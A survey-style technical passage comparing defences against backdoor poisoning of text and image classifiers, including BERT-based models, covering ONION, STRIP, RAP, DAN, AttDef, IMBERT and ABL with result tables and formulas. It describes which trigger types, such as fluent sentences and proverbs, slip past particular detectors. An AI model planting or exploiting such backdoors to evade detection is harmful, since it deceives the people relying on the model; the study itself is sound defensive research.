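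The victim models may have learned different versions of the trigger. If a model responds only when most of the sentence is present, deleting "3D" could be enough to stop the attack. If it responds to "watched this" alone, ONION would have to delete nearly every word. The share of poisoned examples and the length of training could both affect which version a model learns. This explanation would fit the original results on training data, where leftover words from the sentence were enough to plant a backdoor, but none of the four studies tested it.

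ONION's protection also depends on the subject of the text, because a remark about a film blends into a film review but is out of place in a tweet or a news report. Li, Wu and colleagues found that ONION lowered the sentence ASR by 4 points on film-review sentences, 32 on news and 45 on tweets. When He and colleagues used a proverb, "no cross, no crown", for both tweets and news, ONION lowered the ASR by less than 3 points. A proverb is off-topic too, but each of its words is predictable from the others, so deleting one barely improves the fluency of the rest. The 37% that Qi and colleagues achieved on news is therefore a poor guide to how ONION would handle a sentence chosen to fit the text.

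### Replacing GPT-2

Roh, Cheng and Fang (2022), in *MSDT*, replaced GPT-2 with BERT, which can predict a word from the words on both sides of it. Like ONION, their method deletes one word at a time. It scores each shortened text by hiding each remaining word in turn, having BERT predict it from the rest, and adding up the log probabilities. It then removes any word whose deletion gives a score far from the average for that text.

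They tested it only on rare-word triggers, with an ASR of 100% before any defence.

| Dataset | ASR reduction, ONION | ASR reduction, MSDT | Clean accuracy lost, ONION | Clean accuracy lost, MSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84.4 points | 79.5 points | 1.9 points | 0.04 points |
| AG News | 47.7 points | 78.0 points | 0.4 points | 11.3 points |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 42.3 points | 84.0 points | 1.0 points | 1.3 points |

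The large gain on AG News came with an 11-point loss in clean accuracy, which suggests that MSDT was simply deleting more words. DBpedia is the most favourable case, because the ASR fell twice as far there with almost the same loss of clean accuracy. But Roh and colleagues changed the deletion rule and the threshold along with the language model, so the improvement can't be credited to BERT alone.

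The choice of threshold can greatly affect how much protection ONION gives on film reviews. Roh and colleagues used the poisoned sentences released by Qi and colleagues but set the threshold to 0, and the ASR fell by 84 points, compared with 62 in the original paper.

MSDT also takes a lot of computation. For a 20-word text, BERT makes 19 predictions for each of 20 shortened versions, or 380 in total, while ONION needs 21 GPT-2 scorings. The number of BERT predictions grows with the square of the text's length.

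He and colleagues ran ONION with GPT2-large, a larger version of GPT-2, and the rare-word ASR on film reviews was still 72%. Their texts contained up to five triggers, and they did not run a smaller GPT-2 for comparison, so this is not a controlled test of model size. A better language model would not solve the problem of fluent triggers, because it would predict a natural sentence at least as easily as GPT-2 does.

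### Using the victim model to find the trigger

GPT-2 may not flag an inserted sentence as unusual, but the sentence must strongly affect the victim model for the attack to work. Two defences from 2023 look for that effect. Like ONION, they try to remove the trigger from each incoming text, but unlike ONION, they need access to the victim model's internals. A customer who can only send texts to a company's model and read the answers couldn't use them.

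AttDef, the method of Li, Wu and colleagues, works as follows.

1. ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot replaced words, checks the text. If it finds no suspicious word, the text goes straight to the victim model.
2. Otherwise, the victim model classifies the text, and AttDef works backwards through the model's layers to calculate how much each word contributed to the prediction.
3. AttDef replaces every word whose contribution exceeds a threshold with a blank, and the victim model classifies the text again.

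The threshold is the lowest that reduces accuracy on clean validation texts by no more than two points. Li, Wu and colleagues chose ONION's threshold by the same rule. The table shows the average reduction in ASR over three word attacks and one sentence attack.

| Dataset | Average length in words | ONION | AttDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 19 | 44.9 points | 50.7 points |
| Tweets | 24 | 63.5 points | 24.4 points |
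| News | 38 | 68.9 points | 66.9 points |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 0.1 points | 51.3 points |
| Average of the four | – | 44.4 points | 48.3 points |

AttDef leads overall only because of the full-length reviews. Without them, ONION would lead by 59 points to 47. Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that ONION cannot defend long documents, but the choice of threshold probably explains at least part of the failure. ONION lost only 0.3 points of clean accuracy on those reviews, far less than the two points allowed, so it was deleting very little. A well-tuned threshold had worked for Yang and colleagues on Yelp reviews.

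The improvement on sentence triggers is more convincing. AttDef reduced their ASR by 23 points on film-review sentences and 59 on news, compared with 4 and 32 for ONION. AttDef is also about three times faster than ONION, because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the victim model, regardless of text length.

AttDef's main weakness is tweets. Its average reduction on them rose from 24 to 61 points when Li, Wu and colleagues inserted one trigger word instead of three, but that was still below ONION's 69. With several triggers, each one gets only part of the credit for the prediction and may stay below the threshold. Li, Wu and colleagues suspect that the contribution scores are also unreliable for rare words in informal text.

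AttDef gives more protection when the user has the poisoned training data. It can then list the words that repeatedly dominate the model's predictions for one label, and blank them out of every incoming text. This raised the average reduction to 80 points, but also raised the loss of clean accuracy to 2.9 points. For the sentence trigger in news, the reduction was 98 points.

He and colleagues developed IMBERT, which uses gradients to find trigger words. A word's gradient measures how much the loss would change if the model's internal representation of that word changed slightly. IMBERT takes the victim model's own prediction as the correct label, calculates each word's gradient and flags the words with the largest ones. When He and colleagues gave it the number of trigger words, at least 94% of the words it flagged in rare-word attacks were triggers.

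The decisive word in a clean text also has a large gradient, so always deleting the three words with the largest gradients lowered accuracy on film reviews from about 92% to 76%. In "a sometimes tedious film", for example, IMBERT deleted "tedious", and the model no longer classified the review as negative.

He and colleagues fixed this with a cut-off. A backdoored model usually classifies a triggered text with such high confidence that all the gradients are small, including the trigger's. IMBERT therefore deletes a suspect only if its gradient is below 1. The pieces of "tedious" had gradients of 7.1 and 3.9, so the word stayed. With the cut-off, IMBERT lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point on the film-review model with a rare-word backdoor.

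| Trigger | Defence | Film reviews | Tweets | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | ONION | 72.3% | 73.3% | 59.5% |
| Rare words | IMBERT | 60.4% | 73.8% | 43.9% |
| Sentence | ONION | 99.8% | 99.6% | 96.8% |
| Sentence | IMBERT | 18.9% | 40.0% | 2.6% |
| Syntax | ONION | 94.6% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| Syntax | IMBERT | 94.1% | 99.2% | 94.9% |

The table shows the ASR after each defence. IMBERT largely neutralised sentence triggers. Even its 40% ASR on tweets is about as low as a defence could get, because a model without a backdoor got the same proportion of those tweets wrong.

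Rare-word triggers were harder for IMBERT, which always looks for three suspect words, although the texts contained one, three or five triggers. It missed some triggers in some texts and deleted useful words in others. When He and colleagues set it to the exact number of triggers in each text, which a real defender would not know, the rare-word ASR fell to 12% on film reviews, 36% on tweets and 14% on news.

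Neither AttDef nor IMBERT can fix ONION's failures on triggers that are not inserted. When Li, Wu et al. tested AttDef against an attack that replaces words with carefully chosen synonyms, the attack success rate fell by only 2.7 points from 92%. He et al. attribute IMBERT's poor results against the syntactic attack to the attack's paraphrasing software, which often garbles the text. A model without a backdoor made more mistakes on the paraphrases, but it misclassified only 18% of them on film reviews and 22% on news. The attack succeeded on about 95% of the same texts after IMBERT, so most of those successes must come from the backdoor.

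## How do defences that perturb the input and measure entropy compare?

Like AttDef and IMBERT, the older defences STRIP and RAP rely on the trigger's strong effect on the victim model. They perturb the input and reject it if the model's prediction is too stable, whereas AttDef and IMBERT look for the trigger itself.

### STRIP: blending the input with clean images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed this defence, *STRIP*, for image classifiers. It needs some clean images and the victim model's output probabilities, but no access to the model's internals. It handles each incoming image as follows.

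1. STRIP draws *N* clean images at random and lays each one over a copy of the incoming image.
2. The victim model classifies every blend, giving a probability *yᵢ* to each class *i*.
3. STRIP calculates the entropy of each prediction and averages the *N* results.
4. If the average is at or below a threshold, STRIP flags the incoming image.

The entropy of the prediction for blend *n*, and the average, are

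*Hₙ* = −Σ *yᵢ* log₂ *yᵢ*

*H* = (1/*N*) Σ *Hₙ*

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. With ten classes, a uniform prediction has an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If the model puts 99% on one class and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other nine, the entropy is only about 0.11 bits:

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ (0.01/9) ≈ 0.014 + 0.098 ≈ 0.11

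Blending a clean photograph of a dog with one of a ship usually makes the model's prediction uncertain. If the dog photograph carries a trigger still visible in the blend, the model predicts the target label with near certainty every time.

*H* measures how unsure the model is about each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes. A model that gave ten blends ten different labels, each with 99% confidence, would also score 0.11. Clean and poisoned inputs are therefore harder to tell apart on easy tasks, where models are confident about almost everything. In their tests, clean handwritten digits averaged about 0.19 bits, compared with about 1 bit for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

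The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, by choosing an acceptable false rejection rate (FRR), the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. On one CIFAR-10 model, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If the entropies are normally distributed, an FRR of 1% gives a threshold of about 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27, close to the 0.28 that Gao and colleagues report.

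The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs that the detector lets through. Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of dataset and trigger, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each and 100 blends per image. At an FRR of 1%, the FAR was zero for four combinations and 1.85% for the fifth, a small square on handwritten digits, although they state that an FRR of 1% always kept the FAR below 1%. STRIP also detected a trigger that was 90% transparent and a Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and they added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6.

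STRIP has trouble with triggers that work only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that made a model label triggered images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as "horse" 98% of the time, but it worked on only 20% of ships and 12% of trucks. The triggered images still had different entropies from the clean ones, but a defender would need some triggered examples to choose a suitable threshold.

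Weaker backdoors are also harder to detect. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, tested STRIP on a public traffic-sign model with an ASR of 97.4%. The FAR was 7.3% at an FRR of 3%, compared with zero on their own image models, which had ASRs of 100%. Recent results show the same dependence on the type of trigger. In *STEP* (2026), STRIP separated clean from triggered recordings almost perfectly when the trigger was an added sound. In *IDEA* (2026), which tests agents that operate graphical interfaces, STRIP caught 94% of the steps triggered by an image patch but at most 17% with any other trigger.

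### Why mixing texts is harder

Pixels are numbers, so two pictures can be averaged into one in which both remain visible, including any trigger. Words can't be averaged, so in their text version of STRIP, Gao and colleagues replace a random 70% of the words in each copy. The replacements are the most characteristic words of a clean text, meaning those that are frequent in it but rare in other texts.

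However, replacing words can remove the trigger. Gao and colleagues used seven trigger words in reviews of 100 words and ten in complaints of 150 words. With 70% of the words replaced, at least one of seven trigger words remains in 92% of the copies (1 − 0.7⁷), while a single trigger word remains in only 30%.

Suppose that any one trigger word is enough to activate the backdoor, and that a copy has an entropy of 0.05 bits if it still contains a trigger word and 0.60 if it does not. The average entropy across copies is then about 0.10 for a text with seven trigger words but 0.44 for a text with one, which is much closer to the 0.60 of a clean text. Replacing fewer words would preserve the trigger more often, but a clean review would also keep most of its wording, so the model would stay confident about that too. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), STRIP instead adds whole clean texts, which keeps every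 original word but changes the length of the text, which was the trigger there.

Tasks with two classes are harder still, because the entropy can't exceed 1 bit and words from another positive review do little to disturb a positive prediction. Gao and colleagues therefore draw the new words from texts of the class opposite to the model's prediction. On film reviews, this lowered the FAR from 10.3% to 2.05% at an FRR of 3%. On a ten-class task of sorting complaints about financial products, the FAR was 3.5% for one type of model and 0.15% for another. Lowering the FRR to 1% raised the FAR to 7.1% on film reviews, and to 19.6% and 6.1% for the two models on complaints.

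### RAP: adding one tuned word

Yang and colleagues' defence, RAP, adds a word to the text instead of replacing words. They gave a backdoored model random words plus the trigger "cf", and it still chose the target label 99.6% of the time. Adding one more word to a triggered text should therefore hardly affect the model's confidence, so RAP constructs a word intended to lower confidence only on clean texts.

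The defender first picks a label to protect, the one an attacker would most likely target, such as "not spam" in a spam filter. RAP then works in four steps.

1. The defender chooses a rare word and tunes its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. The rest of the model stays the same.
2. The tuning continues until adding the word to the front of clean texts with the protected label lowers the model's confidence in that label by a moderate amount.
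3. The defender measures this fall on clean texts and sets a threshold that nearly all of them exceed. For an FRR of 1%, it is the first percentile.
4. When the model assigns an incoming text to the protected label, RAP adds the word and the model classifies the text again. If its confidence falls by less than the threshold, RAP rejects the text.

If *δ* is the fall in confidence, the tuning minimises the average over clean texts of

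*λ* max(0, *c*_low − *δ*) + max(0, *δ* − *c*_up)

where *c*_low and *c*_up are the smallest and largest acceptable falls, and *λ* is a weight that is normally 1. With bounds of 0.1 and 0.3, for example, a fall from 0.95 to 0.75 costs nothing, while a fall to 0.92 costs 0.07 and a fall to 0.45 costs 0.20. The upper bound is there because a very disruptive word would lower the model's confidence in triggered texts as well.

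Yang and colleagues compared the defences on texts with a single trigger word or sentence. The table shows the FAR with thresholds set for an FRR of 1%.

| Dataset | Rare word, STRIP | Rare word, RAP | Sentence, STRIP | Sentence, RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.9% | 0.2% | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 31.4% | 0.0% | 31.0% | 0.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 5.1% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
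| Tweets | 10.8% | 0.0% | 29.9% | 0.0% |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 72.8% | 0.0% | 82.8% | 0.1% |

At worst, RAP let through 9.7% of poisoned texts, on toxic comments, against an attack that alters only the trigger word's embedding. It detected trigger sentences as easily as rare trigger words, whereas ONION let through more than 93% of texts with trigger sentences on every dataset. Yang and colleagues attribute STRIP's poor results to its word replacements, which can remove the only trigger in a text, and add that texts of different lengths need different replacement rates.

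RAP needs only two predictions per text, while STRIP needs 21 when it uses 20 copies. But RAP requires the defender to change the model's embeddings, so *ConfGuard* (2025) lists it as requiring access to the model's internals. A customer who receives only output probabilities from a company's model could use STRIP but not RAP.

### What each defence measures

| Defence | Change to the input | Measurement | Sign of a trigger |
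|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Deletes each word in turn | Perplexity from GPT-2 | A large fall |
| STRIP | Blends in images or replaces words | Entropy of the victim model's predictions | A low average |
| RAP | Adds one tuned word | The victim model's confidence in one label | Little or no fall |
| ABL | None | Loss on each training example | An unusually early fall |

ONION doesn't use the victim model, so it deletes the same words whether or not the model has a backdoor. STRIP and RAP measure how the victim model's output changes on perturbed inputs, so they can detect a fluent trigger that ONION would miss.

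Like STRIP's entropy, ABL's loss tends to be low when the model is confident, but it also depends on the label supplied with the example. If a ten-class model puts 99% on one class and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is 0.11 bits whatever the label. The loss is 0.01 nats if the label matches the model's prediction and about 6.8 nats if it is one of the other nine. STRIP can therefore check a new input that has no label, while ABL needs labelled training data.

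ONION returns a corrected text for the model to classify, whereas STRIP and RAP reject the input, so a false alarm leaves a clean text unclassified. When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct rejections. If 100 of 100,000 incoming texts contain a trigger, a detector with an FRR of 1% that catches all 100 will also reject 999 clean texts, so about nine in ten of its rejections will be mistakes.

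### An independent test of STRIP and RAP

The OpenBackdoor benchmark gave much worse results. Cui and colleagues tested both defences on BERT with short film-review sentences (SST-2).

| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, STRIP | ASR, RAP | Clean accuracy, STRIP | Clean accuracy, RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned model) | – | – | – | 91.5% | 45.7% |
| Rare word | 100% | 94.1% | 91.0% | 87.4% | 88.7% |
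| Sentence | 100% | 97.5% | 45.9% | 89.0% | 65.8% |
| Syntax | 86.1% | 86.4% | 31.6% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Style | 77.3% | 78.4% | 52.1% | 90.3% | 52.0% |

STRIP gave almost no protection against any of the triggers. Chen and colleagues likewise measured an FAR of 98% and an FRR of about 5% for STRIP on the same dataset with a rare-word trigger. A detector that rejected 5% of texts at random would have had a lower FAR, 95%. STRIP's failure on short texts with one trigger word therefore seems well established.

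The results for RAP are harder to interpret. It roughly halved clean accuracy on the unpoisoned model, from 91.1% to 45.7%. The test set has two classes of nearly equal size, so RAP would have this effect if it rejected nearly every text that the model assigned to the protected label. A threshold set on clean data should have limited such rejections to a few per cent, with or without a backdoor. Tuning the word may have failed on this model, or the threshold may not have carried over to the test texts.

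RAP's rare-word result also conflicts with Chen and colleagues' FAR of 0.6% on the same dataset with the same kind of model, while the benchmark's ASR was 91%. Two of RAP's creators, Wenkai Yang and Xu Sun, also worked on Chen and colleagues' study and may have known better how to tune it. Even so, a defence that works only after expert tuning is risky for a user who has no triggered texts to test it with.

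RAP's most encouraging result in the benchmark was against the syntax trigger, where the ASR fell to about the level of a perfect filter and clean accuracy fell by only two points. But *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that RAP fails against sentence, style and syntax triggers in tests of an attack that adds an extra loss term during training. RAP therefore seems able to detect triggers that contain no odd word, but not reliably.

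### Looking between input and output

Chen and colleagues argue that inspecting a model's inputs or outputs is a poor way to detect triggered texts. An attacker can make the input fluent enough to pass ONION, and a weakened backdoor no longer produces the stable output that STRIP and RAP rely on. In their tests on models backdoored on Yelp reviews and then fine-tuned on clean film-review sentences, RAP's average FAR was 79%, because the added word now lowered the model's confidence in triggered texts too. Yang and colleagues had found FARs below 9% after fine-tuning, but on other combinations of datasets.

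Their alternative, DAN, uses the model's hidden states to check incoming texts, whereas CUBE uses them to check training data. They measured how well each layer separates triggered texts from clean ones using the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random triggered text lies further from known clean texts than a random clean one does. A value of 50% is no better than chance. For a rare-word trigger in BERT, the AUROC was 54% at the first layer and 100% from the seventh to the eleventh. For RIPPLES, it peaked at 99% at the sixth layer and fell to 52% at the twelfth, which is the last. Since the best layer depends on the attack, DAN uses all of them.

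1. The model processes a set of clean texts. For each layer, DAN records the average hidden state of each class and how the hidden states vary around it.
2. For a new text, DAN measures the distance to the nearest class average at every layer.
3. It rescales each distance by the mean and standard deviation of the distances for other clean texts, so that the layers are comparable.
4. It takes the largest rescaled distance and rejects the text if this exceeds a threshold.

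The distance in the second step is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to a deviation in a direction where clean texts vary little. For layer *i*, hidden state *h*, class average *c* and covariance matrix Σ, it is

*Mᵢ* = min over classes of (*h* − *c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *c*)

The next table gives the average FAR over six attacks on BERT, with thresholds set for an FRR of 5%.

| Dataset | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
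|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 77.4% | 39.5% | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| Full film reviews | 27.2% | 25.1% | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Tweets | 36.5% | 67.7% | 18.6% | 9.5% |

DAN rejected slightly more clean texts than the others, for example 6.0% of film-review sentences compared with 4.9% for RAP, but the difference is too small to explain its lead over STRIP and ONION. On the fine-tuned models where RAP's FAR was 79%, DAN's was zero. DAN also needs only one pass through the victim model, although the user must have access to the hidden states and some clean texts.

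DAN performs well largely because it uses several layers. In a test on four of the attacks, its average FAR was 0.8% with all the layers, 23% with only the sixth and 70% with only the last. Using several layers also makes DAN harder to evade. When Chen and colleagues trained backdoored models to keep triggered texts close to clean ones, the overall distances shrank, but triggered texts could still be detected at some layers. Against these models, DAN's FAR was 1.5% when the trigger was a rare word and 10.2% when it was a sentence, while RAP's was about 99% for both.

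In a study outside text, internal features also worked better than outputs. *When the World Lies* (2026) applied STRIP's consistency test to a model used for control, with a trigger added to its camera-like observations. The test had an AUROC of 72% on the model's chosen actions and 100% on its encoder's features.

DAN still missed 30% of triggered tweets in one attack that changed only the trigger word's embedding. On DeBERTa, a newer model than BERT, it missed 45% of triggered film-review sentences when the trigger was a sentence. Chen and colleagues have no theory of why triggered texts end up so far from clean ones, so the separation they measured may not hold for every model or attack.

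## How does ABL isolate poisoned examples and make the model forget them?

ABL acts during training, whereas ONION, STRIP, RAP and DAN examine each new input. A model usually learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and ABL uses this difference to find some of them. Because the poisoned examples share one target label, a small sample of them can be enough to make the model forget the trigger.

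### The loss curves

Li and colleagues demonstrated the difference in speed with nine attacks on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they poisoned 10% of the training images, trained a small image classifier in the usual way, and plotted the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately during training. The loss on poisoned images dropped sharply within the first few epochs (full passes through the training data), while the loss on clean images fell gradually.

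The loss on poisoned images fell more slowly for weaker attacks, such as the clean-label attack CL. At a poisoning rate of 1%, CL had an ASR of only 54%, and SIG, the other clean-label attack, had an ASR of 62%. When Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for the BadNets patch, the loss on poisoned images fell faster at 10% than at 5% or 1%.

The model probably learns poisoned examples faster because the trigger is much more uniform than anything else in the data. Pictures of dogs differ in colour, pose and background, but a BadNets patch looks the same in every picture and always comes with the same label. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a batch of 64 training images contains about six poisoned ones, and all six change the model's parameters in much the same direction. Wu and colleagues measured this with the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average gradient with its variation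 between examples. The ratio stayed higher for poisoned images than for clean ones over a long stretch of training, although in some BadNets cases the loss on poisoned images was no lower.

Newer defences still build on what models learn early in training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that models tend to learn backdoors early, by a simpler path, and adds a side branch to the network to trap what they learn that way.

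### Why dropping the low-loss examples is not enough

Li and colleagues decided against stopping training after a few epochs, deleting the examples with the lowest loss and starting again, because some poisoned images still have a high loss when the average is near zero and would escape deletion. If only 1% of 5,000 poisoned images escaped, 50 would remain. That can be enough for the strongest attacks, including Dynamic and Trojan, whose trigger resembles a watermark.

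Waiting longer would let the model learn the remaining poisoned images, but by then it would also have learned many clean ones. When Li and colleagues trained without LGA for 20 epochs on data with BadNets patches, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss were poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, also conclude that no fixed loss threshold can perfectly separate poisoned images from clean ones, because some clean images have losses as low as poisoned ones. They add that most of the images with the lowest losses are poisoned.

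ABL therefore first widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean examples, then isolates a small sample of those with the lowest loss instead of trying to find all the poison. An example has a low loss only once the model has learned it, so by then the model has already learned the backdoor, and ABL must remove it.

### Local gradient ascent

The first stage replaces the ordinary training loss with

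*L*_LGA = average over (*x*, *y*) in *D* of sign(*ℓ* − *γ*) · *ℓ*

Here *D* is the whole training set, *x* is an image and *y* is its given label, which may be incorrect. The cross-entropy loss on that image is *ℓ*, and *γ* is a threshold that the defender sets, 0.5 by default. The sign function equals +1 when the loss is above the threshold and −1 when it is below.

Training minimizes *L*_LGA. For an image with a loss of 0.9, the sign is +1 and the image contributes +0.9 to the average, so training lowers its loss as usual. For an image with a loss of 0.1, the sign is −1 and the contribution is −0.1. Training can make this contribution smaller only by raising the loss, for example to 0.2, which contributes −0.2. Raising the loss is the gradient ascent in the method's name, and it is local because it applies only to images whose loss is below the threshold.

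A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 61% for the given label (e^(−0.5)), so LGA in effect trains the model to assign each label a probability of about 61% and no higher. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 correspond to 37% and 22%. Li and colleagues tried all three and found that a higher threshold separated poisoned images from clean ones better, though the training loss fluctuated more at 1.5.

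The strength of the push also depends on the loss. A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and converts these scores into probabilities. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* states that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the given label's logit is *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of that label. The size of the push is therefore 1 − *p*.

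| Loss | Probability of the given label | Contribution to *L*_LGA | Effect on the loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 41% | +0.9 | Lowers it | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 90% | −0.1 | Raises it | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | −0.001 | Raises it | 0.001 |

### Why poisoned images get past the threshold

LGA applies the same rule to every image, but the loss on clean images settles near the threshold while the loss on poisoned images drops below it. According to Li and colleagues, this happens because the loss on a poisoned image falls so quickly that it is already well below 0.5 before the reversal has much effect.

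The strengths in the table suggest why a poisoned image's loss then stays low. The loss on a clean picture of a dog approaches 0.5 slowly. Just below that threshold, the upward push has a strength of about 0.39, nearly the same as the downward push just above it, so the loss moves back and forth around 0.5. A poisoned image whose loss has dropped to 0.001 gets an upward push about 400 times weaker.

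Poisoned images also keep each other's loss low, because they all depend on the same trigger. Suppose there are ten of them, one with a loss of 2.30 and nine with a loss of 0.105. The model gives the first image's label a probability of 10%, so training on it strengthens the trigger's effect with a push of 0.9. The model gives the other nine labels a probability of 90%, so training on each of those images weakens the effect with a push of 0.1, or 0.9 in total. The pushes cancel out while nine of the ten images are far below the threshold. This simplified calculation ignores everything in the images except the trigger, but it shows how a few poisoned images that the model hasn't yet learned can keep the loss low on many others. Clean images also share features, but to a much lesser extent.

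### The flooding loss

LGA closely resembles an earlier technique with a different purpose. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, wanted to stop models from becoming overconfident, which happens when training continues to reduce a loss that is already very small. Their flooding loss is

*L*_flood = |*J* − *b*| + *b*

where *J* is the ordinary training loss and *b* is the flood level. Training lowers *J* when it is above *b* and raises it when it is below. Adding *b* at the end makes the value equal to *J* above the flood level but does not affect the gradient.

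With *b* and *γ* both at 0.5, a loss of 0.9 stays 0.9 under both flooding and LGA. A loss of 0.1 becomes 0.9 under flooding and −0.1 under LGA, but training uses only the slope, and both formulas slope upward above the threshold and downward below it.

The methods differ in where they take the average. Ishida and colleagues apply flooding to the average loss of a batch, so the same sign applies to every image in it. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025) points out that this is a drawback in ordinary training, because when the average falls below the flood level, training reverses even for images that the model has not learned yet. For isolating poison, the batch average is an advantage. If the flood level is 0.5 and a tenth of a batch is poisoned with a loss near zero, the average reaches the flood level when the clean images have a loss of about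 0.56 (0.5 / 0.9), and nothing pulls the poisoned images individually up to 0.5.

In Li and colleagues' formula, LGA sets the sign separately for each image. iFlood, a later version of flooding, does the same and has an identical gradient. *AdaFlood* (2023) reports that under iFlood each example's loss converges to the chosen level, which was 0.03 in that experiment. The per-image formula therefore does not guarantee that poisoned images stay below the threshold indefinitely. Any drift back up is probably slow, because the defence was only slightly weaker when Li and colleagues isolated the images after 40 epochs instead of 20.

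When Li and colleagues replaced LGA with flooding at a level of 0.5, the results were similar on four attacks, with LGA slightly better against Blend and Dynamic. BackdoorBench's *defense.abl*, the documentation for its version of ABL, lists both as options. An implementation that applies LGA's sign to the batch's average loss would have the same gradient as flooding.

### Global gradient ascent

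After the first stage, ABL ranks all the training images by loss. It puts the lowest 1% into a suspect set *D*_b and the others into a set *D*_c that it treats as clean. The threshold *γ* has no role in this choice, which depends only on the ranking. The second loss function is

*L*_GGA = (average of *ℓ* over *D*_c) − (average of *ℓ* over *D*_b)

Minimizing this objective lowers the loss on the supposedly clean images and raises it on the suspected poisoned images. The gradient ascent is global, meaning that no threshold limits how high the loss on the suspected images can rise.

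For each image in the second average, the formula only lowers the probability of the label that came with the image. It doesn't assign a new label, so ABL doesn't require the suspect image's correct label, which is unknown.

### The training schedule

In the main text of their paper, Li and colleagues describe two stages. Training uses LGA up to a turning epoch, which is epoch 20 of 100, and GGA from there to the end. In their experiments, however, they inserted a long period of ordinary training between the two:

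1. For 20 epochs, the model trains with LGA at a learning rate of 0.1 (0.01 for traffic signs). The learning rate sets the size of each change to the parameters.
2. ABL computes the loss on every training image and isolates the lowest 1%. On CIFAR-10 this took just under four minutes, compared with about 40 minutes for a standard training run.
3. For 60 epochs, the model trains with the ordinary cross-entropy loss to recover its clean accuracy.
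4. For the last 20 epochs, it trains with GGA at a learning rate of 0.0001, a thousandth of the initial rate on CIFAR-10.

The middle period makes sense because LGA keeps the model from learning the clean images properly. A model that still assigns its training labels a probability of only about 61% is unlikely to be a good classifier. Li and colleagues also used data augmentation only in this period, randomly shifting and mirroring the images and blanking out small squares. Augmenting the images earlier could have hidden some triggers and slowed the learning that ABL relies on to find poisoned images.

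The middle period of training seems to have used only the 49,500 images left after isolation, although the paper's appendix describes it as training on the full dataset. The logs that Li and colleagues published with their code list 774 batches per epoch, with accuracies that match batches of 64 images. At that size, 49,500 images make 774 batches, while all 50,000 would make 782. The difference hardly matters for the backdoor, because most of the poisoned images are still in the smaller set. After this period, the logged model classified 93.2% of clean test images correctly and gave the target label to every image with the trigger.

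The last stage also appears, from the logs, to be simpler than the formula. Progress is logged every 200 batches during the middle period but never during unlearning, so an unlearning epoch probably covers only the 500 isolated images, or about eight batches. If so, unlearning doesn't use the first half of the GGA formula, which protects clean accuracy, and that protection would come from the low learning rate and the small number of updates. The logged run used a learning rate of 0.0005, five times the rate in the paper.

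### How 500 images can undo the work of 5,000

At a poisoning rate of 10%, 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images are poisoned. ABL isolates 500 images. Even if all 500 are poisoned, 4,500 poisoned images remain in the "clean" set and make up 9.1% of it. Deleting the isolated images would therefore do almost nothing to prevent the backdoor, and when Li and colleagues deleted them and retrained the model from scratch, the ASR was still 100%.

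Unlearning works better because the model learns one link between the trigger and its label, rather than a separate rule for each poisoned image. The 5,000 images show different objects but share the trigger and label. Weakening this link raises the loss on all 500 isolated images, and it also affects the other 4,500 because they depend on the same link.

The GGA formula also gives each isolated image 99 times the weight of each other image, because it averages the two sets separately (1/500 versus 1/49,500). If all the poisoned images affect the link between trigger and label equally before weighting, the 500 isolated ones weaken it with a total weight of 1, while the other 4,500 strengthen it with a total weight of 4,500/49,500, or about 0.09. The weakening effect is therefore 11 times as strong. It would be only about twice as strong at a poisoning rate of 50%, and 1.4 times as strong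 at 70%. If the last stage uses only the isolated images, as seems likely from the logs, the other poisoned images don't strengthen the link during that stage.

Li and colleagues published a short demonstration that applies this step to a model with a BadNets-type backdoor, using 500 isolated images.

| Unlearning epochs | ASR | Loss on triggered test images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 0.0007 | 82.8% |
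| 1 | 47.1% | 4.2 | 83.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 15.4 | 82.5% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 22.2 | 82.2% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26.8 | 82.0% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 30.4 | 81.9% |

Most of the change in the ASR came in the first two epochs, but the loss kept rising. A loss of 2.30 would already mean the model gave the target label no more probability than a uniform guess across the classes.

### Why the learning rate must be small

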